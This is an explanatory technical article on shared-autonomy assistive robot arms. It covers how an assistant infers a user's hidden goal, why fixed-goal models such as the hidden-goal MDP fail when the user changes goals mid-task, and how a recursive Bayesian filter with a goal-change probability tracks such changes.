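# Robot assistance when the user's goal is hidden and may change mid-task

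## The problem of helping someone whose goal is hidden

Assistive robot arms help people with limited use of their hands pick up a glass, open a cupboard or eat a meal. The user steers the arm with a joystick or similar device. In shared autonomy, the user and an automatic assistant control the arm together, so the user has less fine steering to do. To help, the assistant needs some idea of the user's goal, meaning what the user is currently trying to achieve, such as grasping a particular cup. This goal is hidden from the robot, which has to infer it, usually from the user's inputs and camera images.

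People also commonly drop one goal for another partway through a task. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that most methods for inferring goals assume such goal changes never happen.

Two cups are 40 cm apart on a table, with the robot's hand midway between them. The user wants the left cup, and each push of the joystick moves the hand 1 cm. After ten pushes to the left, the hand is halfway to the cup, but the user decides they want the right cup instead and starts to push right. By then the assistant has ten pieces of evidence for the left cup, and it may already be driving the hand there itself.

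### States, actions and a hidden goal

The usual way to write down such a task is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has four parts:

- A *state* holds everything about the scene that matters for what happens next: where the hand is, where the cups are, whether the gripper is open.
- An *action* is what an agent can do in one step, here a small movement of the hand.
- *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the present state and the actions. In the example a push to the left always moves the hand 1 cm to the left, whereas a real arm may stick or overshoot.
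- A *reward* scores each step. It is higher when the hand gets closer to the cup that the user wants, and lower when the user has to work for it. Many robotics papers count costs instead and minimise them, which comes to the same thing.

A solution to an MDP is a policy, a rule that picks an action in every state to collect the most reward over the whole task. If the robot knew the user wanted the left cup, it could compute such a policy and follow it.

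*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) begins with this easy case and then hides the goal. It writes the full state as a pair (x, g), where x is the visible scene and g is the user's goal. The robot sees x but never g, so the problem is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. Instead of the goal, the robot observes the user's inputs, which depend on the goal. When the goal is the only hidden part and stays the same throughout, the POMDP is called a hidden-goal MDP. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) uses the same structure for people who push a robot arm with their hands. There the hidden part is how the person wants the job done, for instance how upright to carry a mug of coffee, and the robot has to learn it.

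Because the robot cannot see the user's goal, it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each goal on its list of possible goals (the goal set). In the example, the belief starts at 50% for each cup. A belief can be useful long before it settles on one cup. If the hand had started further back, in front of both cups, moving forward would have helped with either. But the hand starts midway between them, where no movement helps with both.

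### How a push of the joystick becomes evidence

To learn anything from a push, the robot needs a user model: the probability of each user action, given the state and the goal. A model of a perfect user would fail at once, since a single push in the wrong direction would rule out the true goal for good. Most work therefore assumes a "noisily rational" or Boltzmann user, who picks better actions more often:

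P(u | x, g) = exp(β · R(u, x, g)) / Σ exp(β · R(u′, x, g))

Here R(u, x, g) measures how good action u is for goal g in state x, and the sum runs over all actions u′ the user could have taken. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to a joystick user reaching for a tissue with a cup nearby. In that paper, R is the distance a joystick push gains towards the goal, minus a penalty for effort.

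The same R works for the two cups. Suppose the user can only push left or right, and distance is measured in centimetres. Both pushes take equal effort, so effort cancels out. If the user wants the left cup, a left push scores +1 and a right push −1, and the chance of a left push is e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

| β | Chance that the user pushes towards the cup they want |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
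| 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 99.8% |

The rationality parameter β sets how reliable the robot assumes the user is. When β is zero, the robot assumes the user pushes at random, and as β grows without limit, it assumes the user always makes the best push. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) notes that β can also stand for the user's expertise.

Bayes' rule then updates the belief by making each goal's new probability proportional to its old probability times P(u | x, g). With β = 1, the first left push raises the belief in the left cup from 50% to 88%, and the second raises it to 98%. Every left push multiplies the odds on the left cup by e², about 7.4, and every right push divides them by the same number. After ten left pushes, the odds are about 485 million to one. If the user now wants the right cup, they must push right ten times to bring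 the odds back to even, and by then the hand is back where it started. This update is correct for a user with one lasting goal, but when the goal changes, it wrongly counts old pushes as evidence about what the user wants now.

As a precaution, Javdani and colleagues update the belief only from the user's inputs, not from the robot's own movements. Otherwise a robot that favoured the left cup would move left, count that as further evidence for the left cup, and become certain through its own actions.

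According to *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (2021), earlier systems of this kind typically fixed β at 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting β too high is particularly harmful to inference. In the two-cup example, a user whose true β is 0.5 pushes the wrong way 27% of the time, and a robot that assumes β = 3 shifts its odds toward the wrong cup by a factor of about 400 with each wrong push.

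The formula itself is also open to question. It can be derived as the maximum-entropy distribution that fits certain constraints from observed behaviour, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points to other plausible models of noisy choice and calls for richer ones. The objection has some force for assistive robots. A Boltzmann user rarely makes a serious mistake, because the formula makes worse errors less likely, but errors caused by a tremor or a sticky joystick don't follow this pattern. Users also tire. Song, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trajectron V2*, list fluctuating performance among the main reasons why intent is hard to predict, and a single β for a whole session cannot capture those fluctuations.

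### Why the robot does not simply ask

Input devices limit how easily users can tell a robot arm what they want. The arm needs six numbers to fix the position and orientation of its hand and a seventh to open and close the gripper, but the joystick supplied with the Kinova JACO, a common wheelchair-mounted arm, has only three axes. The user therefore has to switch between modes that each control a few of the arm's movements. *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching* (Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2016) found that six able-bodied people doing household tasks spent 17.4% of their time switching modes. They did not get significantly faster at switching over half an hour and more than a hundred switches. Many users have more limited controls than a three-axis joystick. *LAMS* (2025) lists tongue-operated joysticks, head trackers, eye gaze and sip-and-puff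 devices, which the user operates by breathing through a straw. Users also have to answer the robot's questions through these devices, or through some other means that they may not have.

Some goals are also hard to put into words. Javdani and colleagues mention exactly where to set an object down and how large a bite of food to cut. Sometimes the user cannot rely on speech at all. Ghose and colleagues describe a mason on a building site who switches from bricklaying to indoor work when it rains and cannot tell the robot over the noise of the machines.

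Having to signal all the time also takes effort. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) studied a feeding robot that judges from chewing, speech and head movement when the user is ready for the next bite. All seven participants who commented on workload said it was lower when they did not have to signal. But one participant had to keep watch because the robot sometimes missed that they were still chewing.

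Asking the user works in some settings, and better speech and vision models have weakened the case against it. *Beyond Cybathlon* (Scheidemann, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot with an arm, which the operator steers with a mouth joystick. At home the operator can also name a target aloud, but the team left the voice interface out of a timed competition because it needed a stable internet connection and made the operator wait. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025), twelve wheelchair users started each automatic movement by tapping a circle on a touchscreen. Their workload was significantly lower than with the joystick alone, yet only six preferred the system; five preferred the joystick and one had no preference. A compromise is to infer the goal first and then ask the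 user to confirm it. In *I See What You Want* (Jia, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model watches the operator and puts the likely goal into words, and the operator approves it before the robot takes over.

None of these arrangements solves the problem of goal changes. A user who has named or approved the left cup, then decides they want the right one, must interrupt the robot and state the new goal. The first sign of the change will often be a push on the joystick.

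### Four events that look alike

A push to the right after a run of pushes to the left is hard to interpret because it can have at least four causes, each of which calls for a different response from the robot.

| Event | What lies behind the push to the right | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| Goal change | The user wanted the left cup and now wants the right one | Stop helping towards the left cup, discount the earlier pushes, shift the belief to the right cup |
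| Next subtask | The user has grasped the left cup and is taking it to a tray on the right | Keep what the earlier pushes revealed and help with the next step |
| Slip | The user still wants the left cup, but the hand or the device produced the wrong command | Block or correct the command and leave the belief about where it was |
| Correction | The user wanted the right cup all along and is pulling the hand back from a robot that misread the first inputs | Give way and reconsider what the earlier inputs meant |

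The sharpest conflict is between correcting a user's slips and following a change of goal. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, studied slips on a sip-and-puff device, where a user can easily puff hard when they mean to puff softly and so send a different command. Their assistant estimates which command the user meant. If this differs from the measured command and its confidence in the estimate is high enough, the assistant blocks or replaces the measured command. In a test with ten people steering a simulated robot, this reduced completion time, mode switches and workload. But the estimate relies on prior knowledge of what the user is trying to do. If the user has just changed goals and that knowledge is out of date, the same filter would block commands meant for the new goal. Song and colleagues call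 this the action-noise dilemma. They reject the common remedy of handing back control once user and robot disagree by more than a set amount, because even a large disagreement may be unintended.

Waiting helps somewhat. With β = 1, the chance of a single stray push is 12%, and the chance of three in a row is below 0.2%. A few more pushes will therefore usually reveal a slip, though the robot may pull the wrong way in the meantime. Robots that guess the goal from camera images have a similar problem with noise. In *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026), a shift in camera view could make the predicted goal jump and send the assistance in the wrong direction, so the system combines each new prediction with its earlier belief. Even then, low confidence can mean either that the scene is ambiguous or that the user has changed goals.

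The robot cannot use persistence to tell the other three events apart, because a user who has changed goals, moved on to the next step or started to correct the robot will keep pushing right. It has to use the context instead. A gripper closed around a cup suggests that one subtask is over, but it doesn't show what comes next. Jia and colleagues give the example of a person picking up an apple, who may intend to put it on a plate or hand it to someone. They therefore trained their model to name both the current action and the larger purpose it serves. On a scale where 1 means a perfect match in meaning, the model scored 0.82 for the purpose, compared with 0.55 for the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Luna.

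A user's push can be a correction only if the assistant was moving the hand at the time. Losey and colleagues argue that robots should take such interventions as information about what the person wants. A robot that treats them as disturbances returns to its old path as soon as the person lets go, and the person has to push again. Users often have to guess what goal the robot has inferred, because most systems don't show it. In a study with 25 people, Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (*What Is My Robot Thinking?*, 2026) found that displaying or announcing the inferred goal reduced the number of corrections. A robot may also recognize a correction without knowing its cause. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) notes that when the user's input matches none of the proposed forms of help, the true goal may be missing from the robot's list, or the goal may be there and the help for it wrong.

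Researchers have often kept goal changes out of their experiments. Herlant and colleagues noticed that some participants changed their minds mid-motion about where to grab an object, so they prescribed a fixed target in the next study to get cleaner data. That was sensible for a study of mode switching, but anyone building an assistant for daily use still needs to know how a model can follow a goal change without misclassifying the other three events as goal changes, and how well such a model works when real users change their goals.

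## Models that keep the goal fixed for the whole task

The first formal models of assistance assume that the user chooses a goal before the task begins and keeps it until the end. Under that assumption, researchers could prove how well even a simple assistant will perform. The proofs also make it easy to find the step that fails when the user changes goals.

### The hidden-goal MDP

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2006) introduced the assistant POMDP in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) gave the model its present name, the hidden-goal MDP, and proved the main theorems about it in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) collected the model, the theorems and the user studies in a journal article with the same title as the 2006 paper.

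A hidden-goal MDP has nine parts, written (S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G). The right-hand column gives examples from a cooking game that the group used in one study.

| Part | Meaning | In the cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, visible to user and assistant | Where each ingredient is, which shelf is open |
| G | A finite goal set | Eight recipes |
| A | The user's actions | Open a shelf, fetch, pour, mix, heat |
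| A′ | The assistant's actions, usually including "do nothing" | The same, except pouring and putting things back |
| T | T(s, g, a, s′), the chance that action a leads from s to s′ when the goal is g | Mixing turns the ingredients in the bowl into a mixture |
| R | The reward for an action, given the state and the goal | −1 for nearly every action, so shorter is better |
| π | The user model | How a cook making a given dish usually proceeds |
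| I_S | Probabilities of the starting states | All ingredients on the shelves |
| I_G | Probabilities of the goals at the start | Each recipe equally likely |

The user and the assistant take turns, with one action per turn. An episode (one run of the task) ends when either of them reaches the goal or the steps run out. The assistant can use the whole history of states and actions to choose each action, because an action from ten turns ago can still be evidence about the goal. It aims to maximise the expected total reward of the episode, counted from the user's point of view. The user's policy π can be any policy that depends only on the current state and the goal, so the user does not have to be good at the task.

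The initial state and the goal g are drawn at random from I_S and I_G at the start of the episode. After that, T gives only the next state s′, so g never changes. Fern and Tadepalli describe a hidden-goal MDP as a set of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, that share the same states. The assistant starts each episode in one of them without knowing which, and no action leads from one to another.

In the 2006 version, Fern and colleagues justified keeping the goal fixed by saying that the assistant cannot change it. But their model gives every transition to another goal a probability of zero, so the user cannot change goals either.

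### Why the exact solution is out of reach

Hiding the goal makes the assistant's problem as hard as a general POMDP. Fern and Tadepalli proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with a reasonable amount of memory but may take an astronomically long time, and the PSPACE-complete ones are the hardest of them. The result holds even when every action has a predictable outcome. General POMDPs are easier under that restriction (NP-complete), but the user in a hidden-goal MDP can still behave randomly, which keeps the assistant's problem PSPACE-complete.

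The proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance task. An example is the statement "for every x there is a y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)", where x and y are each true or false. The user sets x by flipping a coin, and the assistant then sets y. The hidden goal is one of the two clauses in brackets, and the assistant scores a point if that clause is true. An assistant that always sets y to the opposite of x makes both clauses true, so it always scores the point. In longer puzzles of this kind, the assistant can guarantee the point only if the whole statement is true, and checking whether such statements are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

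The user in this proof acts at random, so the assistant learns nothing about the goal until the episode is over. Fern and colleagues call such cases "pathological" compared with realistic ones. Someone who steers a robot hand towards a cup gives evidence of their goal with almost every push. The theorem makes it very unlikely that a fast, exact method exists for all hidden-goal MDPs, but it is no reason to expect trouble with users who act with a purpose.

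### Help that the user can ignore

Fern and Tadepalli therefore narrowed the model to one in which bad help does no harm. In a helper-action MDP, each user action has a matching helper action, and the assistant offers one before every user action. If the offered action is acceptable for the user's goal, the user takes it and the assistant scores 1. If not, the user takes some other acceptable action and the assistant scores 0. The next state of the world depends only on the user's action.

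The standard example of these models is a doorman. The user walks through a grid of rooms and must open a door before each step. The assistant opens one of the four doors in advance. If that door is useful, the user walks through and saves an action. Otherwise the user opens another door, which takes no more effort than without an assistant.

An assistant that knew the goal would score on every turn, so the regret of any other assistant, which is how far its score falls short of that, equals its number of misses. Finding the policy with the fewest expected misses is still PSPACE-complete if the world itself is random, but a simple rule comes close to that minimum.

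The rule keeps a list of the goals that the history H has not ruled out, the consistent goal set C(H). For each possible offer, it adds up the starting probabilities of the goals on that list for which the move would be acceptable, and it makes the offer with the highest total:

offer = the action a that maximises I_G(C(H) ∩ G(s, a))

Here G(s, a) is the set of goals for which action a is acceptable in state s. The rule is myopic because it accounts for only the next move. It is also coarse because it either rules out a goal or leaves it at its starting weight, however well the goal fits the evidence.

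Suppose the doorman's user wants one of four objects:

| Object | Starting probability | Acceptable door |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | North |
| B | 30% | East |
| C | 20% | East |
| D | 10% | West |

The assistant opens the east door because east has a total probability of 50%, compared with 40% for north, even though A is the most likely single goal. Only A remains if the user goes north instead, and only D remains if the user goes west. In either case, the remaining goal had at most half of the total probability before the user moved.

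Fern and Tadepalli's proof shows that this always happens after a miss. There are two cases:

- The offered move was acceptable for goals with less than half of the remaining probability. The rule picks the offer with the highest total, so the move that the user made instead cannot have had a higher one. Only goals that accept the user's move survive, and together they hold less than half.
- The offered move was acceptable for goals with at least half of the remaining probability. A user with any of those goals would have taken the offer. The refusal rules them all out, and at most half is left.

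After k misses, the goals on the list therefore have a combined starting probability of at most 1/2^k. The true goal g is always on the list, so its starting probability I_G(g) is also at most 1/2^k. This means the number of misses is at most log(1/I_G(g)), with logarithms to base 2 here and below. In the example, a user who wants A can cause at most one miss in the whole episode, and a user who wants D at most three.

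Averaged over the goals, this limit is the entropy of the starting distribution, H(I_G) = Σ I_G(g) · log(1/I_G(g)). Entropy measures in bits how uncertain the goal is at the start. For the four objects it is about 1.85 bits, so the assistant can expect fewer than two misses, no matter how many rooms the user crosses. With n equally likely goals, the entropy is log n, so the assistant would miss at most seven times with 226 goals.

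No assistant could do much better in every case. Fern and Tadepalli describe a task with n possible goals, shaped like a binary tree, where the user turns left or right at each fork with equal probability. Any assistant misses half the time, for a total of (log n)/2 misses. They left open whether the true limit is nearer to log n or to half of it. If the assistant starts with wrong goal probabilities I′, the bound grows by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(I_G ‖ I′), which measures how far I′ is from the true distribution I_G. An assistant that knows nothing about the user's habits can treat all goals as equally likely, and it will never miss more than log n times.

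### Tests with doors and recipes

Fern and colleagues tested assistants on twelve computer science graduate students at Oregon State University, who played two games in a single session. In the doorman game, the player crossed a grid of 49 cells to collect wood, food or gold. In the cooking game, the player made one of eight recipes from six ingredients on two shelves, and the assistant could take several actions in a row before the player's next turn.

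The assistants in these tests used hindsight optimisation, a finer method than the coarse rule. They assigned a probability to each possible goal and picked the action with the highest average value, weighted by those probabilities. One version calculated these values from a fixed model of a typical user. The other simulated how the user would finish the task alone after each possible piece of help.

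| Game | Method | Actions needed without help | Actions with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorman | Simulation | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Doorman | Fixed model | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Cooking | Simulation | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Cooking | Fixed model | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

The figures without help are the calculated number of actions a perfect player would have needed. Real players would probably have needed more, so the savings are probably underestimated. A doorman that opened doors at random would have saved 25%, and one that knew the goal would have saved 78%. The player always had to open the first door, which accounts for the remaining 22%. Players also liked being free to take roundabout routes, and the assistant still saved them about half of their actions when they did.

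Planning further ahead added little. In tests with simulated doorman players, searching three moves deep raised the saving from 54% to 62%, but it also increased the assistant's time per action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the cooking game, deeper search made no significant difference.

The entropy bound does not cover the cooking game, because players there could not ignore the assistant's actions, such as fetching the wrong ingredient. The savings were still as large as in the doorman game, which suggests that the approach works beyond the cases where the theorem applies. In a third test, closer to everyday use, the assistant suggested folders to a simulated user for 810 recorded requests to open or save a file. The user needed 1.23 clicks on average, compared with 1.37 with the method already in use and about 2.6 with the Windows default.

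None of these tests included a goal change, since the game gave each player a goal for every round. In the 2006 paper, Fern and colleagues explain that they assigned goals because players in earlier, informal trials had often changed theirs partway through. The savings therefore apply to people who keep to an assigned goal.

### The shared-autonomy POMDP

A doorman and a walker act on different things, but the user of an assistive arm and the robot's software both move the same hand. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, defined a model for this case with six parts, (S, A, T, C^rob, U, Ω):

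- S contains pairs (x, g) of a robot state x and a goal g.
- A contains the robot's actions, such as velocities of the hand.
- T moves the robot from x to x′ and leaves g as it is.
- C^rob is the cost of a robot action, given the state, the goal and the user's latest input.
- U contains the user's inputs, which serve as the robot's observations.
- Ω is the user model.

The robot looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost. Costs in a POMDP do not normally depend on observations, but Javdani and colleagues allowed this so they could penalize the robot for departing from the joystick command, because earlier studies had found that people like to stay in control. In the 2015 version, only the robot's action moves the arm. In the longer 2017 version, the user's input u and the robot's action a both move it, so the next state follows T(x′ | x, u, a). With their linear approximation,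 both versions produce the same motion, which is the user's command plus the robot's.

The goal is as fixed here as in the hidden-goal MDP, but the way to reach it is not. A goal is an object, and each object has several targets, for instance sixteen ways to grasp a ball. When the robot chooses how to help, it takes the cost of reaching the object to be the cost of reaching the cheapest target:

V_g(x) = min V_κ(x), over all targets κ of goal g

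When the robot interprets the user's input, it replaces the minimum with a soft minimum, −ln Σ exp(−V_κ(x)), to which every target contributes. If two grasps of a cup would cost 3 and 5, the minimum is 3 and the soft minimum is 2.87. The robot recalculates these values from the hand's current position, so it can still help a user who starts towards the handle and then decides to take the cup by the rim, since both grasps belong to the same cup. This model would have worked for the participants in Herlant and colleagues' mode-switching study who changed their minds about where to grab an object, but a change of mind about which object to grab would have caused problems.

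Javdani and colleagues place their model in the same family as the hidden-goal MDP. The models differ mainly in what the assistant may do and the consequences of its mistakes. In Fern and Tadepalli's model, the user and assistant alternate between discrete actions, while Javdani's robot sees the joystick input first and responds at once with a continuous movement. Wrong help from a doorman has no penalty, but a robot that pulls the hand towards the wrong cup forces the user to pull it back, so the entropy bound does not apply to shared control. It does apply to assistants that only make suggestions, such as a screen that proposes the next object to grasp, provided that a wrong suggestion takes no effort to dismiss.

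In both models the user also plans without considering the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a block-building example to show why this matters for correcting a robot. A person and a robot each add one block to a small stack. One target shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. That move suits both shapes, so it is only weak evidence for the first. A robot that gave the first shape a probability b now gives it 2b/(1 + b). If b was below one third, the new probability is still below one half, and the robot puts its block on top. The person's only other move, a block on top, would also have spoiled the shape. A robot that expects people to choose informative moves takes the side block as a clear sign of the first shape and completes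 it correctly.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also fix the goal at the start, but their example is relevant to goal changes. After a change, the evidence for the old goal acts like a strong prior belief in the wrong shape in that example, and the user may be unable to stop the robot with any single move.

Models from outside this line of work mostly assume a fixed goal or do not address whether it can change. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that shared-autonomy POMDPs need the goal set, the user model and the robot's dynamics in advance. Their assistant can do without all three and learns from rewards which action to take for a given scene and user input. It keeps no list of possible goals, so it cannot wrongly rule one out, but it also has no explicit way to represent a change of goal. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026),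 in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study how much power people keep when a robot acts alongside them. They divide the interaction into windows and fix the goal within each one. Users can change goals between windows, but a robot would have to know where each window ends to make use of this.

### What breaks when the goal changes

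In a helper-action MDP version of the two-cup example, only left pushes are acceptable for the left cup and only right pushes for the right cup. The user's first left push removes the right cup from the consistent goal set. Ten pushes later, the user decides on the right cup and pushes right, which removes the left cup and leaves the set empty. Every possible offer then has a total of zero, so the myopic rule gives no basis for choosing among them, and nothing the user does later can return a goal to the set. The entropy bound fails at the same point because its proof requires the true goal to stay in the set throughout.

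An empty set at least shows that something is wrong, but the assistant may also become certain of a goal the user never had. Suppose the doorman's user sets out for object B and goes east, which leaves B and C as possible goals. In the next room, the user decides to fetch A instead and turns north. If north also leads to C but not to B, only C remains, and the assistant will open doors towards it.

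With a Boltzmann user model, the assistant never rules out a goal completely, so its belief can recover after the user changes goals, but as slowly as in the earlier two-cup example.

The group that introduced the hidden-goal MDP recognised early that a user's goal may change mid-task. Its 2006 follow-up paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance – Evaluation, Open Problems and Extensions*, describes a cook who has opened a bag of vegetables for a salad but wants something warm because it is cold outside. A few actions that lead away from the salad should be enough to suggest a new goal, but the assistant would reach that conclusion only slowly. The paper concludes that the model needs to represent goal changes explicitly, and suggests that breaking goals into subgoals might help. Fern and colleagues still list the problem as future work at the end of the 2014 article, where they call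 it "extremely important for building practical systems" to model users who forget their goals, overlook details or change their intentions.

Adding only a transition function for the goal to the definition of the hidden-goal MDP allows the goal to change during the task. *NOPA* (2023), which deals with household assistants, includes such a function, p(g′ | s, g, a_H, s′), which gives the probability that goal g becomes g′ when the helper takes action a_H and the world moves from s to s′. The hidden-goal MDP is the special case in which g′ always equals g.

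### A bound for users who change goals

The entropy bound can still hold when goals change if the assistant counts goals differently. The extension below is original to this reference, not taken from Fern and Tadepalli's work.

A model with a fixed goal can also describe a user whose goal changes, if the whole sequence of goals is treated as a single goal. If the user makes m moves in an episode and has goal g_t at move t, that single goal is the sequence (g₁, g₂, …, g_m), which stays the same throughout the episode. For example, a user who wants the left cup for ten moves and the right cup for the next ten has the single goal "left ten times, then right ten times". The user's acceptable moves at step t are those that suit g_t, so once a step counter is added to the state, they depend only on the state and the sequence. The result is an ordinary helper-action MDP, so the theorem applies.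 If the assistant follows the myopic rule over sequences, its expected number of misses is at most the entropy of the sequence.

That entropy is easy to work out for a simple goal-transition model. With n possible goals, the first goal contributes at most log n bits. At each of the m − 1 later steps, the goal changes with probability Δ, and each of the other n − 1 goals is equally likely to replace it. Whether a change happens contributes h(Δ) bits, where h(Δ) = −Δ log Δ − (1 − Δ) log(1 − Δ) is the binary entropy. Which goal comes next contributes another Δ log(n − 1). Altogether:

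expected misses ≤ log n + (m − 1) · [h(Δ) + Δ log(n − 1)]

For four goals and twenty moves, this gives:

| Δ | Expected goal changes per episode | Bound on expected misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 13.9 |

With Δ = 0, the formula reduces to the original bound for equally likely goals. For Δ > 0, the bound grows with the length of the episode, because a user who may change goals never becomes fully predictable. Most of the increase comes from not knowing when a change will happen. At Δ = 0.01, each expected change adds about 9.7 misses to the bound, 8.1 from its timing and 1.6 from the choice of the new goal. Above Δ ≈ 0.175, the bound exceeds the total number of moves, 20, and is uninformative.

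The bound covers every task of this kind, and in easy tasks the assistant will do far better than the bound. If each of the four goals calls for a different move at every step, a single move reveals the current goal. The assistant then misses the first move three times out of four, and after that it misses once per change. At Δ = 0.1, this gives about 2.7 misses, compared with a bound of 13.9.

The argument requires the goal changes to be independent of the assistant, so that the whole sequence of goals could be drawn at random before the episode starts. This assumption fails if the assistant's offers affect what the user wants later, as when a user who planned to fetch gold settles for wood because the door to the wood is already open. It also fails for the general form of the transition function in *NOPA*, where the next goal may depend on the helper's action. In this simple version, the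 changes also can't depend on what happens in the scene.

The assistant also needs the correct value of Δ. If it assumes the wrong one, the bound increases by the Kullback–Leibler term from the earlier theorem. If the true Δ is 0.1 and the assistant assumes 0.01, the bound rises by about 4.0 misses. If the values are reversed, it rises by about 2.0. Fixed-goal models assume Δ = 0, which gives every sequence with a goal change zero probability and makes the extra term infinite, so they have no guarantee when users change goals, even rarely. When Δ is uncertain, overestimating it is therefore safer than underestimating it.

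Four goals and twenty moves allow about 1.1 trillion goal sequences, but the assistant doesn't have to list them. Sequences that fit the user's moves so far and share the same current goal have the same possible continuations, so one running total per goal is enough. After each user move, the assistant sets the totals of the goals that don't fit the move to zero. It then moves a share Δ of each remaining total to the other goals, divided equally. In the two-cup example with Δ = 0.01, the totals after ten left pushes are 99 to 1 in favour of the left cup. The first right push sets the left cup's total to zero, so the assistant misses once and offers the right cup from the next move on.

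This quick reaction is correct only if the user never slips. If the user still wants the left cup but accidentally pushes right, the assistant mistakes the slip for a goal change and switches to the right cup. It then mistakes the next left push for a change back, so it misinterprets both pushes. To tell a slip from a change of mind, an assistant needs both a value for Δ and a user model that allows for mistakes.

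## Tracking a goal that can change

*Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* (Jain and Argall, 2018) combined a change probability Δ and an error-tolerant user model in a filter for assistive robot arms. The filter keeps an estimate of the user's hidden goal and revises it with every new observation.

### The recursive Bayesian filter

The filter begins with a belief, normally the same probability for each of the n goals. Every update then has five steps:

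1. Predict what the user wants now, before looking at the new input. Each goal keeps a share 1 − Δ of its probability and passes Δ/(n − 1) to each of the other goals.
2. Multiply each goal's probability by the likelihood of the new input, meaning the chance that a user with that goal would have made it.
3. Normalise, so that the probabilities add up to 100% again.
4. Take the goal with the highest probability as the current guess.
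5. Compute the confidence, which is the gap between the two highest probabilities.

The first three steps fit into one formula:

b_t(g) ∝ P(u_t | x_t, g) · Σ P(g | g′) · b_{t−1}(g′)

Here b_t(g) is the belief in goal g after update t, and the sum runs over all goals g′ that the user may have had one update earlier. P(g | g′) is the goal-transition model, which equals 1 − Δ if g and g′ are the same goal and Δ/(n − 1) if they differ. With Δ = 0, the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged, and the filter reduces to Bayes' rule with a fixed goal. With Δ = (n − 1)/n, the prediction step makes all goals equally likely, so the updated belief depends only on the latest input.

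Suppose the goals are a cup, a bowl and a spoon, Δ is 0.1, and the next input is three times as likely if the user wants the bowl as if they want either of the others.

| | Cup | Bowl | Spoon | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old belief | 80% | 15% | 5% | 65 points |
| After the prediction step | 73% | 18% | 9% | 55 points |
| After the input | 54% | 39% | 7% | 15 points |

Without the prediction step, the same input would have left the cup at 62%, with a confidence of 27 points.

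Jain and Argall set Δ to 0.1 and β, the assumed rationality of the user, to 0.045. They smoothed the observations with a two-second moving average to even out noisy or corrective commands. Their full version multiplies two likelihoods. One measures how close the robot's hand is to each goal, and the other measures how well the user's command agrees with the command the robot would give for that goal. Once the robot starts to help, the distance term counts the robot's own movement as evidence of the user's goal, a feedback loop that Javdani and colleagues took care to avoid.

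The β of 0.045 is much smaller than the values in the earlier two-cup table, but its effect depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. Jain and Argall call their score cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1, yet their formula takes the arccosine, which gives an angle. If the score is a cosine, the best possible direction is only 1.09 times as likely as the worst. With two goals in opposite directions and Δ = 0.1, the user's commands alone could never raise the belief above 61%. If the score is an angle in degrees, a command that points 24 degrees closer to one goal than to another favours the closer goal by 3 to 1. Degrees are more plausible because the robot gave no help until the confidence passed 30 points, and a belief of 61% gives a confidence of only 22 points.

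Other systems use the same goal-transition model. *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021) applies it, with the same symbol Δ, to an operator who steers a mobile robot remotely. *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference* (2021), which infers where an observed robot is heading, multiplies the belief by 1 − ε and adds a uniform distribution with weight ε. For n goals, this is equivalent to the same model with Δ = ε(n − 1)/n, because the uniform distribution returns some probability to the goal it came from. With two goals, an ε of 0.1 gives a Δ of 0.05.

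### Inference from distance and from the whole path

Jain and Argall compared their filter with two older methods that have no goal-transition model. The first, "amnesic" inference, looks only at where the hand is now. Its confidence in a goal is

c(g) = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance from the hand to the goal and D is one metre, the reach of the arm.

In the two-cup example, the hand starts 20 cm from each cup, so both cups score 0.8. After ten pushes to the left, the left cup scores 0.9 and the right cup 0.7. If the robot helps only once the scores differ by 0.3, the hand must first come within 5 cm of the left cup. If the user switches to the right cup after the ten pushes, the left cup keeps the higher score until the hand crosses the midpoint, even though every push since the switch has pointed right. The method reacts late even though it stores no past inputs, because the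 hand's position is the sum of all earlier pushes.

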